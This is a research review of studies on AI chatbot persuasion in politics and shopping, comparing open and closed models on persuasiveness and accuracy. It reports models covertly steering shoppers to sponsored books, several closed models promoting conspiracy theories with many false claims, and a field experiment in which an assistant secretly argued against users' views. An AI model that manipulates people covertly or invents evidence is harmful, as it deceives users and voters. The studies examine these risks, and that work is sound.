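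Conversation mattered more. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. A month later, however, GPT-4o's advantage had almost disappeared. Its conversations still had an effect of about 3.2 points, compared with 3.0 for the short message. Conversations had kept 36% to 42% of their original effect, depending on the set of issues, while the message had kept about half of its smaller original effect. If this pattern holds more widely, an open model that writes good short messages could have nearly the same lasting effect as one that holds good conversations. The researchers followed up only on GPT-4o, so it is not known whether the effects of open models fade at the same rate.

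Finally, the researchers estimated how persuasive a combination of the best model, instructions, training and personal data could be. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, then measured the effect in those. It was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed, compared with 9.4 and 15.2 across all conversations. The strongest closed models scored highest under the fact-based instruction, so these figures better indicate what a well-equipped user of a closed model could do in 2025 than what a user of an open model could do.

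### Whether open models share the advantage of speed and volume

In a 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI out-persuaded expert human debaters. The researchers attributed this advantage to how much information the AI could produce and how quickly. They tested only closed models, so the study doesn't show whether the same explanation applies to open ones.

Open models almost certainly share closed models' speed advantage over human debaters. A human debater has to recall a statistic, check it and type it out, and any modern language model writes faster than that. An open model's speed depends on the hardware, which an operator can rent, not on who owns the weights. The reward-model method is slower because the system writes a dozen replies for every one it sends, although with enough hardware it can write them at the same time.

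The role of volume, meaning the number of checkable claims a model makes, is less certain. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among models with company post-training. The same pattern appeared in the open models, where the reward model made the Llamas more persuasive and increased their output by about one claim per conversation. Open models can write long answers full of facts, so there is no reason to expect that they can't persuade this way.

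But making more claims does not always make a model more persuasive. Under the fact-based instruction, Grok-3 made about 35 claims per conversation and moved opinion by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved it by 15.5. Something else must matter too, perhaps how relevant the facts are, how well the model connects them to the listener's doubts, or how believable they seem. Grok-3's claims were also less accurate. A small open model that knows fewer relevant facts could make just as many claims and persuade fewer people. Its operator could partly make up for this by pasting a briefing document into the instructions or connecting the model to a search engine.

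Open models probably share most of closed models' advantage over human debaters, because people have the same limits on speed and recall whichever model they debate. They may share less of the best closed models' advantage over other models, since that seems to depend on choosing facts well.

### A shopping experiment with newer models

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether chatbots could steer people towards particular books. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five models, two of them open (DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B) and three closed (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro).

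When the researchers told the models to promote the sponsored books, 61% of participants chose one. On the search page, where sponsored books appeared at the top, 22% did. With a chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, only 27% did, so the active promotion raised the rate, rather than the chat format. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the rate from 61% to 56%, which could be chance. Telling the models to hide what they were doing lowered it to 41%, but fewer than one participant in ten could then identify the promoted books.

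The next table gives the percentage of people who chose a sponsored book with each model.

| Model | Weights | Told to promote | Promotion with label and warning | Told to hide the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Open | 64.2 | 52.6 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | Open | 63.7 | 60.5 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 47.6 | 60.0 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 67.9 | 55.6 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 62.5 | 48.7 | 50.6 |

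Salvi and colleagues found no significant difference between any two models in any condition. They suggest that the ability to persuade shoppers belongs to current leading models as a class. That may be right, but each number in the table comes from only about 80 people, and groups of that size can hide a large gap. If the true rate is around 60% for both models, the standard error of the difference between them (the typical size of a gap produced by luck alone) is:

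√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 80 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points

A difference normally has to be about twice its standard error to be significant, which here means at least 15 points. For the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it would have to be about 22 points. In practice, the required differences were larger because the researchers compared many pairs of models and corrected for the added risk of false positives. With the promotion hidden, Gemini 3 Pro's 22-point lead over DeepSeek v3.2 was not significant after the correction. Active promotion raised the overall rate by 34 points over neutral descriptions, so even if an open model were little more than half as good at promotion as a closed one, a single comparison in this experiment could easily miss the difference.

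Averaged over the three conditions in the table, 53.0% of people chose a sponsored book with the two open models and 52.1% with the three closed ones. The 95% margin of error on that 0.9-point difference is a little under six points either way, so these open models were not dramatically worse than these closed ones at selling books. GPT-5.2 was the weakest of the five when simply told to promote and nearly the strongest when the books carried a label, which suggests that much of the variation between individual models is due to chance.

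The implications for politics are less clear. Facts persuaded people in the *Science* study, but the models in this experiment mostly won people over in other ways. In conversations where the reader chose a sponsored book, the models had more often attached caveats to the other books, described them flatly, or linked the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. They described sponsored books less analytically than the others. A reader choosing between unfamiliar novels also has little reason to resist a suggestion, while a voter may have held an opinion on immigration for decades. The experiment does show that two open models, as their developers published them, and three leading closed models will follow an instruction to steer people covertly.

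### A simulated vote

Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested more open models, but without human participants (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). One model tried to change the vote of another model that was playing a voter. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly small open model from ByteDance, succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 65.3% for GPT-5.2, the lowest rate of the ten models tested.

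Those two results, which favor open models, are not typical. The highest score, 94.4%, went to Doubao Seed 1.8, a closed model from the same company. The four open models averaged 79% and the six closed ones averaged 83%. In a second test, where the models tried to reverse another model's opinion, the open models succeeded 93% of the time on average and the closed ones 92%. Neither test shows a clear advantage for either group.

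The models also rank differently in the two tests. Doubao came first in the voting test and last in the opinion test, with a success rate of 82.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first in the opinion test and came seventh in the voting test. If persuasiveness were one general ability that these tests measured well, the rankings should be more alike. A model that is able to persuade might also score low if it was trained to avoid manipulation and the test requires it.

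A bigger problem is that AI voters may not respond as people do. Liu and colleagues found that the models playing voters agreed too readily, which they attribute partly to training that rewards models for pleasing users. When they trained models to resist persuasion, opinions shifted by up to 62% less. The scores therefore depend heavily on the model playing the voter. They are reasonable evidence that openness makes little difference to how well a model persuades another model, but weak evidence about human voters.

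### What the capability lag implies

The debate study and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* used human participants but tested only closed models. Any estimate of how today's open models would compare at political persuasion has to rest on older experiments and the models' general ability.

Open models are not far behind closed ones in general ability. In Raschka's ranking, Kimi K3.1 Pro lags by 93 days and Amazon's Ergo lags by 177. The two versions of GPT-4o give a rough idea of how much such a lag might matter for persuasion. The later version came out 233 days after the earlier one and was 3.5 points more persuasive. If closed models always improved at that rate, and if open models trailed by as much in persuasion as in general ability, a 93-day lag would make an open model about 1.4 points less persuasive than a closed one, and a 177-day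 lag would make it about 2.7 points less persuasive.

Both assumptions are doubtful. The first probably favors closed models too much, because the GPT-4o update was an unusually large jump. Grok-3, released at about the same time, was 2.7 points less persuasive than the updated GPT-4o, though it is thought to be much larger. There may also be a limit to how much a ten-minute conversation can change anyone's views, in which case open models would eventually catch up because the leading models would stop becoming more persuasive.

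The evidence on the second assumption conflicts. In an earlier experiment with human participants on nine controversial topics, the Shanghai researchers found a strong link between a model's general ability and its success at persuasion. If that is generally true, open models should be a few months behind in persuasion too. But in the *Science* study, the March 2025 GPT-4o was more persuasive than two models thought to be considerably larger, and the older GPT-3.5 was about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. A ranking of general ability would not have predicted those results. An open model whose post-training happens to favour dense, well-chosen facts could therefore persuade better than closed models that rank above it in general ability, and an open model that is excellent at programming could persuade rather badly.

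The gap is therefore most likely small, with large differences between individual models on both sides of it. Today's leading open models are far more capable than the closed models of spring 2025, so it would be surprising if the best of them could not match the 12 points measured for GPT-4o then. Testing for the gap would also be fairly cheap. In the third *Science* experiment, around 9,000 conversations across four models were enough to detect most differences of about 1.2 points, which is slightly smaller than the gap a 93-day lag might produce.

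## Whether open models are less accurate when they persuade

Open models do not seem to be less accurate than closed ones. In the *Science* study, the two open models that Alibaba had trained for chat were nearly as accurate as GPT-4o, and the least accurate of the large models were closed. A model's accuracy depended more on its developer's training and on its instructions than on whether its weights were public. The instructions are the bigger worry with open models, because anyone who downloads one can write all of them.

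### How the researchers scored accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a search-enabled version of GPT-4o to fact-check 466,769 claims, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100. A half-true statistic can pass that test, but the main results were the same when they used average scores instead.

Two professional fact-checkers also scored 198 of the messages, and their average scores correlated at 0.84 with the model's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is accurate enough to compare thousands of conversations, but not to decide whether a particular claim is true. All 198 messages came from GPT-4o, so the check doesn't show whether the scoring works equally well on Llama or Qwen. An OpenAI model might also score other OpenAI models too generously, but it gave GPT-4.5 some of the lowest scores among the large models, so any such bias was probably small.

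Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The table gives this percentage for 11 models under ordinary conditions, without the persuasion reward model. A dash means the researchers did not use the model in that experiment.

| Model | Weights | Who did the post-training | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | Open | The researchers | 40 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open | The researchers | 69 | 71 | – |
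| Qwen1.5-72B | Open | The researchers | 74 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Open | The researchers | 74 | 77 | – |
| Qwen1.5-72B-chat | Open | Alibaba | 82 | – | – |
| Qwen1.5-110B-chat | Open | Alibaba | 83 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | OpenAI | – | 83 | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Closed | OpenAI | 85 | 80 | 89 |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | OpenAI | – | 70 | 81 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Closed | OpenAI | – | – | 76 |
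| Grok-3 | Closed | xAI | – | – | 69 |

Accuracy scores are comparable only within a column, because GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher in the third experiment than in the second. In the first experiment, Alibaba's two models were less than three points behind GPT-4o. In the second, GPT-4.5 was wrong roughly 30% of the time, about as often as the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-3.5 was 13 points more accurate than GPT-4.5, though it was released more than two years earlier.

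### Size and training

Larger models were more accurate when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of about five percentage points in the share of claims that were accurate (the plausible range was 2.3 to 7.8). Most of the gain came among the smaller models, with accuracy rising from 40% for Qwen1.5-0.5B to 71% for Qwen1.5-14B. Llama-3.1-405B, with about a hundred times the computing power of Qwen1.5-14B, reached only 74%. Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and accuracy.

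Qwen1.5-72B was much more accurate with Alibaba's own training (82%) than with the researchers' generic training (74%). As with persuasion, the generic training makes most of the study's open models look worse than the versions people usually download. Alibaba's version was also more persuasive, so a developer can evidently improve accuracy and persuasiveness at once.

### Accuracy in real election campaigns

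The *Nature* study with the Harris and Trump chatbots described earlier also included experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The chatbots argued for one of two leading candidates in each country, and a search-enabled model from Perplexity scored their statements from 0 to 100. The table gives each model's estimated average score under the standard instructions. The last column shows how many points lower the model scored when arguing for the right-leaning candidate (Pierre Poilievre in Canada, Karol Nawrocki in Poland) than for the other.

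| Country | Model | Weights | Average accuracy | Shortfall for the right-leaning candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | GPT | Closed | 81.0 | 2.9 |
| Canada | DeepSeek | Open | 78.6 | 2.2 |
| Canada | Llama | Open | 82.4 | 1.4 |
| Poland | GPT | Closed | 79.1 | 7.6 |
| Poland | DeepSeek | Open | 77.9 | 5.0 |

In Canada, one open model was slightly less accurate than the closed model and the other was slightly more accurate. In Poland, the difference could be due to chance, and the choice of candidate affected accuracy much more than the choice of model.

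The shortfall was far larger in the United States, where the pro-Trump chatbot scored about 22 points lower than the pro-Harris one. To see whether this was specific to their system, the researchers had 12 other models write an opening message to each of 400 participants. The pro-Trump messages were again much less accurate. The most accurate of the 12 models, Qwen2.5-72B, and the least accurate, Llama-3.3-70B, were both open, with average scores of 62 and 38. DeepSeek-V3, also open, averaged 59, and GPT-4o averaged 54. These scores are low partly because they cover only first messages. In the original conversations, accuracy rose by more than five points with each further message.

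A politically biased fact-checker could have produced the same pattern, so the researchers asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans about the ratings of 80 statements. On average, this balanced group agreed with every rating. The ratings describe what the chatbots wrote, not how honest the candidates were. The shortfall did not appear in a Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs, where the two sides were about equally accurate. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven, so they spread more errors for one side even when instructed to be truthful. If so, a campaign for a right-leaning candidate could unintentionally spread more false claims than its opponent, whether it used an open model or a closed one.

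### Tests of election facts in 2026

Newer tests have mostly measured how well chatbots answer voters' questions, which is a different task from persuading them. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (September 2026), ISD, a research group that studies extremism and online manipulation, tested six models on questions about voting in the US midterms. The table gives the percentage of answers that were accurate, specific and complete.

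| Model | Weights | Accurate and complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed | 84 |
| Grok 4.3 | Closed | 66 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 63 |
| Muse Spark | Closed | 61 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse than the two best closed models but about as well as the other three. An answer could also fall short without being wrong, for example by leaving out a registration deadline. ISD found that 12% of responses could seriously mislead a voter. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

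DeepSeek relied on outdated information more than any other model in the test. That problem could get worse for open models in general, because a downloaded copy gets no new information after its training ends. Someone who runs a 2026 model during the 2028 campaign will get old deadlines and perhaps old candidates unless they connect it to a search engine or give it current documents.

One open model is too few to show how open models as a group compare with closed ones, and other tests don't settle the question. Forum AI asked four closed models (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok) more than 3,100 questions on politics and other news topics, and found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). An older test, described in AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable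 Election Information* (2024), included two open models, Llama 2 and Mixtral, and three closed ones. Expert testers judged half of all the answers inaccurate and found no model clearly better or worse than the others.

### What persuasion costs in accuracy

The accuracy gap between open and closed models is small, but the methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. The two Llama models' share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points when the persuasion reward model selected their replies. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower.

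The instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence had a larger effect on some models. When told to use high-quality facts, the models made many more claims, but a smaller share of them were true. The next table covers the four models in the third experiment, all closed. The last column estimates the number of inaccurate claims by multiplying the total number of claims by the share that were inaccurate.

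| Model | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, fact-based instruction | Claims per conversation, fact-based instruction | Inaccurate claims per conversation, fact-based instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 90% | 84% | 11 | about 2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 72% | 22 | about 6 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% | 28 | about 11 |
| Grok-3 | 73% | 45% | 35 | about 19 |

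In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate (29.7% in the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues and 30.0% in the published version), compared with an average of 16% across all conditions. Conversations with those combinations also contained about four times as many claims as average, so a person in one would have read about seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

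Vargiu and Nai conclude that persuasion and accuracy seem to trade off against each other. That is a fair description of these methods, but not of every way of changing a model. Alibaba's training improved both persuasion and accuracy. Fine-tuning the Llama models on successful conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate without noticeably changing how persuasive they were. Grok-3 was less accurate and less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o. In the Canadian experiment, telling the chatbot to argue without facts lowered its accuracy by nearly five points, so avoiding evidence does not make a model more truthful.

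### Why falsehood looks like a by-product

The *Science* study suggests that the models persuaded people by making many claims rather than by lying, and that the errors were a side effect of making so many.

The most direct test is the condition, mentioned earlier, in which the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make information up. Compared with the normal fact-based instruction, the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence because the instruction changed the model's behaviour so little. About 73% of its claims were still accurate. A model that invented most of its evidence might have been more persuasive or less.

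The researchers also compared the conditions within each experiment, looking at the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones together. In the third experiment, the estimates were:

change in persuasion = 0.31 × number of claims − 0.30 × number of inaccurate claims

An additional accurate claim was therefore associated with 0.31 more points of persuasion. An additional inaccurate claim counts in both terms, so it was associated with only 0.31 − 0.30 = 0.01 points, or almost nothing. Inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion in any of the experiments after controlling for the total number of claims. The conditions also differed in other ways, so this correlation doesn't prove that false claims are useless, but it fits the result from Llama.

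A likely explanation is that models run out of facts they can state reliably. A model asked for two reasons to reopen a local hospital can mention waiting times and travel distances, but if asked for 25, it may start producing exact percentages that it has no good source for. If this is right, a campaign could remove many of the errors by giving the model a search engine or a checked briefing, with little or no loss of persuasive power. That would not satisfy someone who objects to a release because of the persuasion itself.

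### When the conclusion itself is false

Both sides of most policy debates have true facts to cite. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) covers a harder case, conspiracy theories. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it. The researchers measured how far each person's belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100. They didn't use a control group because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in people who talked about something else.

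In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to remove its refusals raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard GPT-4o performed about the same, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, so its safeguards, whatever they were, made almost no difference.

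In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its case for the conspiracy theory fell from 23% to 6%, and the increase in belief fell to 4.6 points, roughly a third of the earlier effect. Its ability to argue people out of conspiracy theories hardly changed. Belief rose less partly because the model didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did promote the theory, it was 64% as effective as before.

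This limits the by-product explanation. Invented evidence seems to add little to an argument about tax policy, but it seems to help when the conclusion is false and little true evidence supports it. Some campaign messages resemble the tax argument, while a claim that officials rigged the count is closer to the conspiracy theories.

Fact-checking claims one at a time would also miss some misleading conversations. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points, and GPT-4o under the accuracy instruction raised it by 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to true statements that the model selected or arranged to suggest something false.

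The fourth experiment used four newer closed models with their normal safeguards, and gave them permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the conspiracy | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory despite its instructions, and sometimes declined to take part. People who talked to it believed the theory less afterward. A capable model can therefore resist an instruction to mislead, although the other three models did not. Of those three, Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most. This is another sign that the number of false claims a model makes does not reliably predict how well it persuades.

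These results are somewhat reassuring. When a second chatbot corrected the false claims straight afterwards, belief fell below its starting level. People were also much less willing to post about a conspiracy than to believe in it a little more. But the researchers who arranged the correction knew exactly what each person had been told, and a voter who has talked to a dishonest chatbot at home will rarely get such a correction.

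### When the operator writes the instructions

All the persuading models in these conspiracy experiments were closed, so applying the results to open models takes some inference. The accuracy instruction was a few sentences in the system prompt. A company that offers an open model to the public can add those sentences, but someone running a private copy can leave them out or replace them with permission to lie.

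Whether people would remove an accuracy instruction depends on what they want. A campaign arguing for lower taxes has little reason to, since false claims did not make the models in the *Science* study more persuasive and could embarrass the candidate. Someone who wants voters to believe that a polling station is destroying ballots has a strong reason to remove it, so the instruction would mainly restrain people who were not trying to mislead anyone.

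GPT-5.2's behaviour is more useful as a safeguard because it persisted under an instruction to mislead. OpenAI's customers cannot turn it off with the kind of system prompt change used in this experiment. But if a developer released the weights of a model that behaved the same way, an operator could try to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning.

Closed models do not have a good record here either. In early 2026, anyone with access to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4 could apparently get them to argue for a conspiracy theory just by asking. Keeping these models' weights private did not by itself prevent the misuse, but it meant that Anthropic, Google and xAI could change how their models respond for every customer at once, which the developer of a published model cannot do.

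## Whether persuasion in experiments carries over to elections

Some of the effect probably carries over, but much less than the experiments suggest. Chatbots have changed how people said they would vote during real election campaigns, and one openly persuasive conversation can sway ordinary registered voters considerably. But such conversations rarely happen unless somebody arranges them. When researchers had a chatbot slip political arguments into everyday conversations for eight weeks, opinions barely changed. The difficulty of getting voters into a persuasive conversation therefore seems to limit the effect at least as much as the model's skill does, and a persuasion score measures only the skill.

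### Chatbots in three national elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, the *Nature* study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, is the closest researchers have come to testing chatbots on real election choices. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), and said how likely they were to vote and for whom. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot over about eight minutes and answered the questions again. The researchers randomly assigned which candidate the chatbot supported and whether it talked about policy or personality. Another 1,530 people took part in Canada and 2,118 in Poland.

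In these experiments, the researchers compared people who had talked to a chatbot supporting one candidate with people who had talked to a chatbot supporting the rival, with no neutral control group. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each produced only half of the gap between the groups. The table lists candidate preference, in points on the scale, separately from stated vote, in percentage points of participants. The gaps for Canada and Poland come from conversations under the standard instructions.

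| Chatbot's candidate | Gap in preference between the two groups | Gap in stated vote for this candidate | Rise in stated vote after this candidate's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris (US) | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Trump (US) | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Carney (Canada) | 10.0 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Poilievre (Canada) | 10.0 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| Trzaskowski (Poland) | 9.9 | 9.5 | – |
| Nawrocki (Poland) | 9.9 | 6.3 | – |

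The last column is the most useful for thinking about elections. After participants talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points. This figure compares participants' answers with their own earlier ones, so it includes any change that would have happened without persuasion. The researchers also chose the US analysis of stated votes only after the experiment.

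Press coverage mostly used the bigger numbers. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reported that the chatbots moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in many cases, and Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* gave 10 points as the average for Canada and Poland. The American effect was less than a third as large, probably because nearly everyone had already made up their mind about Trump. Less settled opinions seem to move further. In the Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs, people without a strong view ended up 23 points apart depending on which side the chatbot took. A local referendum that few people have thought about may be easier to influence than a presidential race.

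The chatbots also affected how likely people said they were to vote. The pro-Harris chatbot raised this likelihood by 2.4 points among Harris supporters, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised it by 2.6 points among Trump supporters. Neither detectably changed it among the other candidate's supporters. Many participants had already put their chance of voting at 100%, which left no room for an increase. In Canada, the chatbots had no overall effect on turnout intentions.

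All of these results are survey answers given minutes after a chat. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made them more guarded than an unsuspecting voter or more willing to listen. Vargiu and Nai add that in a real campaign people can ignore a chatbot, and that many other messages compete with it. For comparison, they put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

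### How much of the effect lasts

A conversation in September matters to an election in November only if its effect lasts. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on policy attitudes remained after a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found something similar when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that states should let unauthorised immigrants pay the lower college fees that residents pay. Support for the policy rose by about 13 percentage points right after the conversation and was still about 5 points higher roughly a month later. On an index of three related questions, 57% of the effect remained.

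The evidence is weaker for candidates. Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later and estimated that about a third of the change in preference had lasted. They based this estimate on whether the people whose ratings had changed most during the experiment still differed most from their first answer. This method makes good use of a small sample, but other things can look like lasting persuasion. For example, someone who answered carelessly at first and carefully both times afterwards would look as if the chatbot had permanently changed their preference.

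A more direct test compares the two groups at the follow-up, when the gap in candidate preference was 26% of its original size and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. In stated votes, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 points more likely to choose Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one, but the gap in votes for Trump had vanished. It is reasonable to assume that about a third of an effect on votes lasts a month, but the true share could be much lower.

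### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that a persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, dated 25 November, tested what happens without that guarantee. They built an assistant with most of the features of ChatGPT or Claude and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks in August and September 2026.

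- The covert group (1,422 people) used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against each person's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the assistant without those instructions.
- The overt group (632 people) also used the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

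Under the secret instructions, the assistant could mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the topic was already something like jobs, taxes or money. Someone who asked whether automation threatened their job might read that a basic income is one idea for dealing with it, followed by a reason to like or dislike the idea.

Velez and colleagues measured opinions with three questions and reported the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. They also worked out what the results would mean if the question about a basic income of $1,500 a month were put to a referendum.

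| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points in the imagined referendum | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero across the three questions combined. It is not distinguishable from zero in the imagined referendum, where the margin of error runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. The overt effect is large. Both effects were measured in the same survey with the same pool of voters, so differences in the people or the topic cannot explain the contrast.

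The covert effect was weak partly because most people seldom encountered the argument. The assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but by the end 40% of the group had never seen basic income mentioned.

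Rarity does not explain everything, though. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of reading at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives an estimate for the people who actually read one:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the overt effect. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many of these arguments as people whose chats had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A typical covert conversation included only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in a typical overt one. That left little room for the facts that made chatbots persuasive in the *Science* study.

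The models themselves could persuade people. In a test with 1,000 people before the launch, a single conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the assistant's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. The test is a rare direct comparison of an open and a closed model on a political question. DeepSeek V3.2, which is open, had about two-thirds of the effect of Claude Sonnet 5, which is closed and newer.

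Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger. Those experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation has begun, but a chatbot cannot force users into one. A company could make its chatbot push harder, but even with this gentle version, the covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to think the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

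A chatbot has its best chance to persuade voters when they bring up elections themselves, but they don't do so often. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of Claude conversations in the US during the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. On the researchers' own assistant, 0.74% of conversations were about the midterms.

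### What the field experiment leaves open

The experiment is a good test of the insider scenario described earlier, and its results make that scenario less alarming. It is a poorer test of what a stranger might do with downloaded weights, because a stranger has no established assistant with loyal users and would more likely set up overt conversations by text, telephone or social media. The experiment confirms that such conversations can persuade voters, but it doesn't measure how many voters a campaign could get to take part.

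The experiment did not involve candidates either. The researchers picked basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect even smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election. Lin and colleagues' American results support this expectation, since three rounds of open argument about Harris and Trump changed few votes. Other features of the design also favoured persuasion. Participants earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, and the news stories and suggested topics created extra opportunities for persuasion.

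Other features of the experiment made persuasion harder than it would be for a determined company. The researchers changed only the models' instructions. They neither trained the models to persuade nor steered their web searches towards slanted sources. Participants had used the assistant for only a month, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material. Nobody knows whether the small effect lasted, because the researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later after seeing the first results.

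### Phone calls and campaign texts

A campaign can contact voters instead of waiting for them to raise politics. Researchers at Brigham Young University and Purdue University tested this kind of conversation by telephone in a study published in *PNAS*. They recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025 and had an AI caller discuss either defence spending or aid to the poor with each of them (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*).

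The calls lasted two to three minutes, according to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Век. The system turned the person's speech into text, sent it to GPT-4o and read the reply aloud in one of 14 synthetic voices. It asked for the person's opinion and then gave several arguments for the other side. On average, people's views moved towards the side the AI had argued for.

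The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a male voice persuades better than a female one. Overall it did not, though *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary from the researchers' laboratory, reports that female voices were at a disadvantage when they took positions that clash with gender stereotypes. The more important result for elections is that spoken AI can change opinions in a call shorter than most of the text conversations in other studies. An open model could presumably do what GPT-4o did in these calls. But the participants had joined a survey panel and knew in advance that they would be dealing with an AI, so we can infer little from the experiment about how many voters would stay on the line with an unknown caller.

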